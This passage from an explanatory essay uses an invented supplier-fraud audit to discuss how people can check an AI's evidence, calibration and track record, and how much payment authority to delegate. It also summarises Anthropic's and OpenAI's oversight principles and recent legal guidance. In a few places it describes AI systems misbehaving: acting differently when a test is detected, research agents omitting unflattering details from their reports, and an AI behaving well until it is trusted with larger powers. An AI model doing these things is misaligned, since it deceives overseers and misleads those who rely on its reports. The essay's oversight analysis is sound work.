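As an alternative, Barnes considers making *z* a neural network with written labels that say what its parts detect. People would have less to read, but they would have to check that the labels were right. A part labelled "husky" might really detect snow, and the network would perform just as well on the original photographs. *Imitative Generalisation* presents the whole idea as a research proposal with serious open questions.

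Barnes hopes that debate, or a similar procedure, could help people use a statement too long to read. Two AI systems would argue about what *z* implies for one supplier, each quoting the sentences that supported its side. A thousand pages of plain statements are much easier to search than two million emails, but the director would again need an opponent that could find the one exception that clears the supplier.

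## What should an AI say and do when others cannot check its evidence?

Even if a second AI has looked for exceptions, the director will usually decide after reading a short memo. The AI can make that memo much easier to check than a recommendation with twelve citations. This invented example concerns a supplier that has made 30,000 deliveries in three years:

> I recommend holding all payments to this supplier for one day and asking it about refunds, but not ending the contract on this evidence. A program compared all 30,300 of the supplier's invoices with our delivery notes, and I then opened the 9,000 emails that mention the supplier by name. I could not read 3,100 scanned pages and had no access to our bank statements. The supplier seems to have charged twice for 300 deliveries. I found refunds for 60 of them and none for the other 240, which total €96,000. The supplier has probably kept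 most of that money (70 percent), but my confidence in this estimate is low without the bank statements. I would withdraw the accusation if they showed refunds for most of the 240 charges. On 3 March, a clerk at the supplier copied us into an email by mistake: "Leave the second invoice in. They never check." The strongest evidence against my conclusion is an email from the supplier's accountant on 14 May: "The spring duplicates went back through the group account." I could not find those refunds. The review software drew 20 of the 300 charges at random, and an accounts clerk opened the files. Nineteen were double charges, and one covered two separate deliveries. The clerk did not check for refunds.

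The director now has two leads that weren't in the original memo. She can get the bank statements, and she can see that a search by the supplier's name would miss emails about a "group account" under another name.

Researchers have tested some parts of this memo separately, but others are only proposals:

| Part | Reason for including it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The director can judge whether the evidence is enough for this particular step | Proposal |
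| What the AI searched and did not search | A gap in the search may hide the decisive document | Proposal for memos, though a Connecticut court ordered an expert witness to disclose similar information |
| Counts for and against | Totals leave less room for choosing favourable examples | Proposal |
| Exact quotations | The director can compare them with the claims in seconds | Tested: law students worked faster and more accurately with quotations, recommendations and explanations together |
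| Strongest contrary evidence | The director would otherwise see only one side | Partly tested: two models gave fewer one-sided verdicts after listing evidence on both sides |
| Random sample | It shows how often the AI's labels are right | Courts use such samples to estimate recall, but their effect on readers of a memo is untested |
| Confidence | Auditors can later compare the stated probability with the outcome | Tested for human analysts' forecasts. In one test, AI models were almost as confident when wrong |
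| What would change the conclusion | The director knows what to look for | Proposal |

The software that runs the AI should supply the figures on what the AI opened, since research agents have left unflattering details out of their own reports. The AI should also limit each claim to what it checked. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in scientific literature reviews, cites research finding that AI summaries of studies were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain overly broad generalisations. In the supplier memo, "I found no refunds for 240 charges" could easily become "The supplier never refunds double charges".

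### Building a track record

The director can't tell from the memo whether 70 percent is a good estimate, but she can find out whether the AI's earlier estimates were good. An AI is *calibrated* if claims it gives a 70 percent probability turn out to be true about 70 percent of the time. If it gave 50 accusations a probability of 90 percent and auditors confirmed 45, its estimates matched the results exactly, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 78 to 97 percent.

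Calibration doesn't guarantee that an AI is useful. If one supplier in ten is dishonest, an AI that gives every supplier a 10 percent chance of dishonesty is perfectly calibrated but can't help the director choose whom to investigate. She also needs to know how well it separates honest suppliers from dishonest ones. To find out, auditors have to examine some suppliers that the AI cleared, and they should reach their verdicts before reading its memos. If the manufacturer counts uncontested accusations as correct, a false accusation will improve the AI's record when the supplier goes bankrupt and doesn't contest it.

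The manufacturer could get faster results by testing the AI on questions with known answers. It could take 40 suppliers that auditors have already investigated, remove the auditors' findings from the archive, and ask the AI about each one. The cases should include honest suppliers with suspicious-looking records, because otherwise an AI that accuses every supplier would score well.

People can test a search by checking whether it finds documents they already know are relevant. Under the ARISMA guidelines, people first choose a small "must-find" set of studies that any good search should return. An AI suggests further search terms, specialists edit the search, and the team tests it against the must-find set and revises it until it finds enough of those studies. Moghaddam and Alipour treat a search that misses known studies as a failure, not "a near miss". They based the guidelines on earlier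 research and consultations with 21 specialists, and did not run a trial to see whether the guidelines improve reviews.

Testing a search on the same documents used to repair it can overstate how much it finds. A search that finds 60 percent of relevant documents would find all ten in a random set of ten relevant documents only 0.6 percent of the time. But if the team adds search terms for each document the search missed, the search will soon find all ten, even if it has hardly improved elsewhere. The team therefore needs a second test set that it hasn't used for repairs. Well-known studies may also be easier to find than obscure ones, so a test set made up of them could overstate how much the search finds.

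The manufacturer could also plant documents in a copy of the archive. It might add 30 credit notes, some under the names of sister companies, and see whether the memo reports them. If any were missing from the memo, the manufacturer could check the software's log to see whether the AI had failed to find them or had found them and left them out.

If an AI reports all 30, people can be 95 percent confident only that it would report at least 90 percent of similar documents. Moghaddam and Alipour describe a similar limit in a real review of opioid policies. Researchers estimated that GPT-4 had wrongly excluded no articles, but the upper confidence limit was still 5 percent.

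### From checkable cases to uncheckable ones

An AI's track record covers only the cases that people could check, and those may also be easier for the AI. Suppose an AI has made 1,000 findings. Auditors could check 800 of them, and the AI was right on 95 percent of those. If it was right on only 60 percent of the other 200, its overall accuracy was 88 percent, but its record would still be 95 percent. The director couldn't tell from that record that her case belonged to the harder group.

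The auditors may also miss the same evidence the AI missed. Suppose that 20 of 100 accusations are false, and that in eight of those the supplier had paid refunds through a company with another name. If the auditors search only under the supplier's own name, as the AI did, they will confirm those eight accusations. The record will then show 88 correct accusations instead of 80 and omit the errors that are hardest to find.

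Training can widen the difference. Where developers can't recognise correct answers, they may reward answers that merely look convincing. A model can also learn a rule that works on all the checked cases but fails elsewhere, as in Barnes's example of a system that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A model might also detect a test, perhaps because planted credit notes look too neat, and search more carefully than usual.

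The best remedy is to investigate a few of the cases that people usually cannot check. Often the only obstacle is that checking every case would cost too much. The manufacturer could choose one in 50 difficult cases at random and pay investigators to spend several weeks on each, interviewing the supplier and tracing payments through other companies. The AI must not know in advance which cases will be chosen. Even a few such investigations would provide better evidence about difficult cases than checks of hundreds of easy ones. Some questions, such as what a supplier's owner intended, may remain unanswered even then.

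### Holding a payment and ending a contract

Suppose the AI can also operate the payment system. It could then stop a payment before the director reads anything.

The strictest rule would let the AI act only on what its overseers can verify. The director can check the 19 double charges in the sample, so the AI could write to the supplier about those. She can't verify that the supplier failed to refund the other charges, so the AI couldn't hold all payments on that basis, even for a day, or end the contract. This rule protects an innocent supplier from the AI's confident mistakes, and it works even if the AI is dishonest. But it gives up much of the benefit of having a machine read two million documents.

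Waiting a week to go through the bank statements would cost the manufacturer only about €600 if the supplier is guilty, because the disputed €96,000 built up over three years, at about €88 a day. The strict rule would be much harder to defend if the supplier were about to receive €1 million and close its account.

Others would let the AI do more as its record grows. If auditors had upheld 48 of its last 50 requests for a one-day hold, the director might let it place the next one itself and tell her afterwards. Contracts end far less often, so its record on ending them would be short. Four correct recommendations out of four would still be compatible with a true success rate of 47 percent. Its record on holds doesn't make up for this, because ending a contract raises other questions, such as whether anyone else can supply the parts. An AI with bad aims could also behave well in small matters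 until people trusted it with large ones.

The required checking could instead depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Suppose holding payments for a day costs €500 if the supplier is innocent and saves €2,000 if it is guilty. The hold is worthwhile if the chance of guilt is above 20 percent (500 out of 2,500). If wrongly ending the contract would cost €2 million, including the supplier's losses, and rightly ending it would save €200,000, the chance of guilt must exceed about 91 percent. At 70 percent, the AI could hold payments for a day but not end the contract.

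ARISMA applies a similar principle to research. An AI may suggest search terms under fairly light supervision, but it must match a human standard in tests before it helps decide which studies to include. Reviewers never accept text it generates as evidence in itself.

This approach seems the most sensible of the three, because it considers the harm from waiting as well as the harm from acting. But it depends on accurate estimates of harm, which the AI may also supply. A one-day hold could ruin a supplier that has to pay wages that evening, and 30 one-day holds in a row would stop payments for a month. Each hold should therefore expire unless a person renews it, and the manufacturer should limit how many the AI can place. The AI's track record still matters, because the calculation is unreliable if the AI's 70 percent estimate is not calibrated.

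### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave, addresses what Claude should do when it is sure of something that people can't confirm. Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust on the evidence available to them. This applies even if Claude is confident, and right, that acting against human oversight would do good, and even if people would agree given the same evidence.

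Anthropic admits that this restraint will sometimes prevent a good outcome. It accepts this because people can't yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to tell justified defiance from dangerous defiance. Claude can still object openly or decline to take part. The company expects to allow AI systems more independence as trust grows, but it considers it a much larger step to give them high-stakes power that nobody can take back.

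OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human oversight. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) that a new principle on oversight belongs to the highest level, which no instruction in a conversation can override. Under this principle, a model must accept that it can be wrong even when confident, and that its judgment doesn't outrank the legitimate decisions of the people in charge. It must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, pause or stop it, and it must not hide relevant information from them. It should raise disagreements through proper channels.

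*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another passage, under which a model may predict what a user would decide after more thought but shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. In the supplier case, the AI might reason that the director would certainly stop the payments if she had read all two million documents. Under OpenAI's rule, that would be a reason to show her the evidence, not to stop the payments for her.

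The supplier has less protection than the director. According to 日本時事新聞, a model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. The new version moved this principle from the highest level to one that users can override, so the director can give the permission even though the supplier would bear most of the harm. Mowshowitz regrets the move. He also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they give a model little guidance in difficult cases.

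OpenAI also wants models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test, so that they behave the same way in tests as in use. Otherwise, a track record would mean little. But Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". So a manufacturer that wants to be sure the AI can't end a contract should withhold that access in the payment software.

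### Records for prosecutors, explanations for individuals

Governments have begun to ask what evidence companies can provide about decisions they left to AI. On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo on how prosecutors should evaluate companies that develop or use AI. Robinson reports that prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions and warnings people gave, the decisions they made, and what the system did. They may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several computer systems.

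One of the memorandum's examples is *zero data retention*, under which a model's provider doesn't store the customer's prompts or the model's answers. This protects confidential data, but if the manufacturer keeps no copies either, nobody can later establish which documents the AI opened. Prosecutors should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the manufacturer kept other evidence.

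The memorandum creates no new legal obligations and prescribes no method of keeping records. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department doesn't intend to be a "general regulator" of AI. Under the memorandum, prosecutors should examine whether a company's controls were a reasonable response to the risks of the work it delegated, an approach that resembles the rule that ties checking to harm. Telling an AI to "follow the law" isn't enough to show that the controls work. In the Department of Justice's announcement (2026), Stephen Weiss, a co-chair of its AI task force, urged companies to limit what agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing.

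None of this entitles a wrongly accused supplier to see the records, because the memorandum only guides prosecutors who are investigating a company.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions about them, along with the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring, managing workers and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

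The right has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date under the amended *Article 113*. But the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right before then. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the same December date for the duties of companies that provide or use high-risk systems, including competent human oversight.

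The supplier probably couldn't use Article 86 even after that date, because Annex III doesn't list audits of suppliers. An employee might be able to use it if, for example, the manufacturer used an AI to monitor its staff and dismissed a purchasing clerk for approving the double charges. The clerk could then ask what part the AI had played and what the main grounds for the dismissal were. The manufacturer could answer by describing the AI's role and citing the approvals. Article 86 doesn't expressly require the manufacturer to reveal how many documents the AI searched, what the AI left out, or whether anyone had looked for evidence in the clerk's favour.
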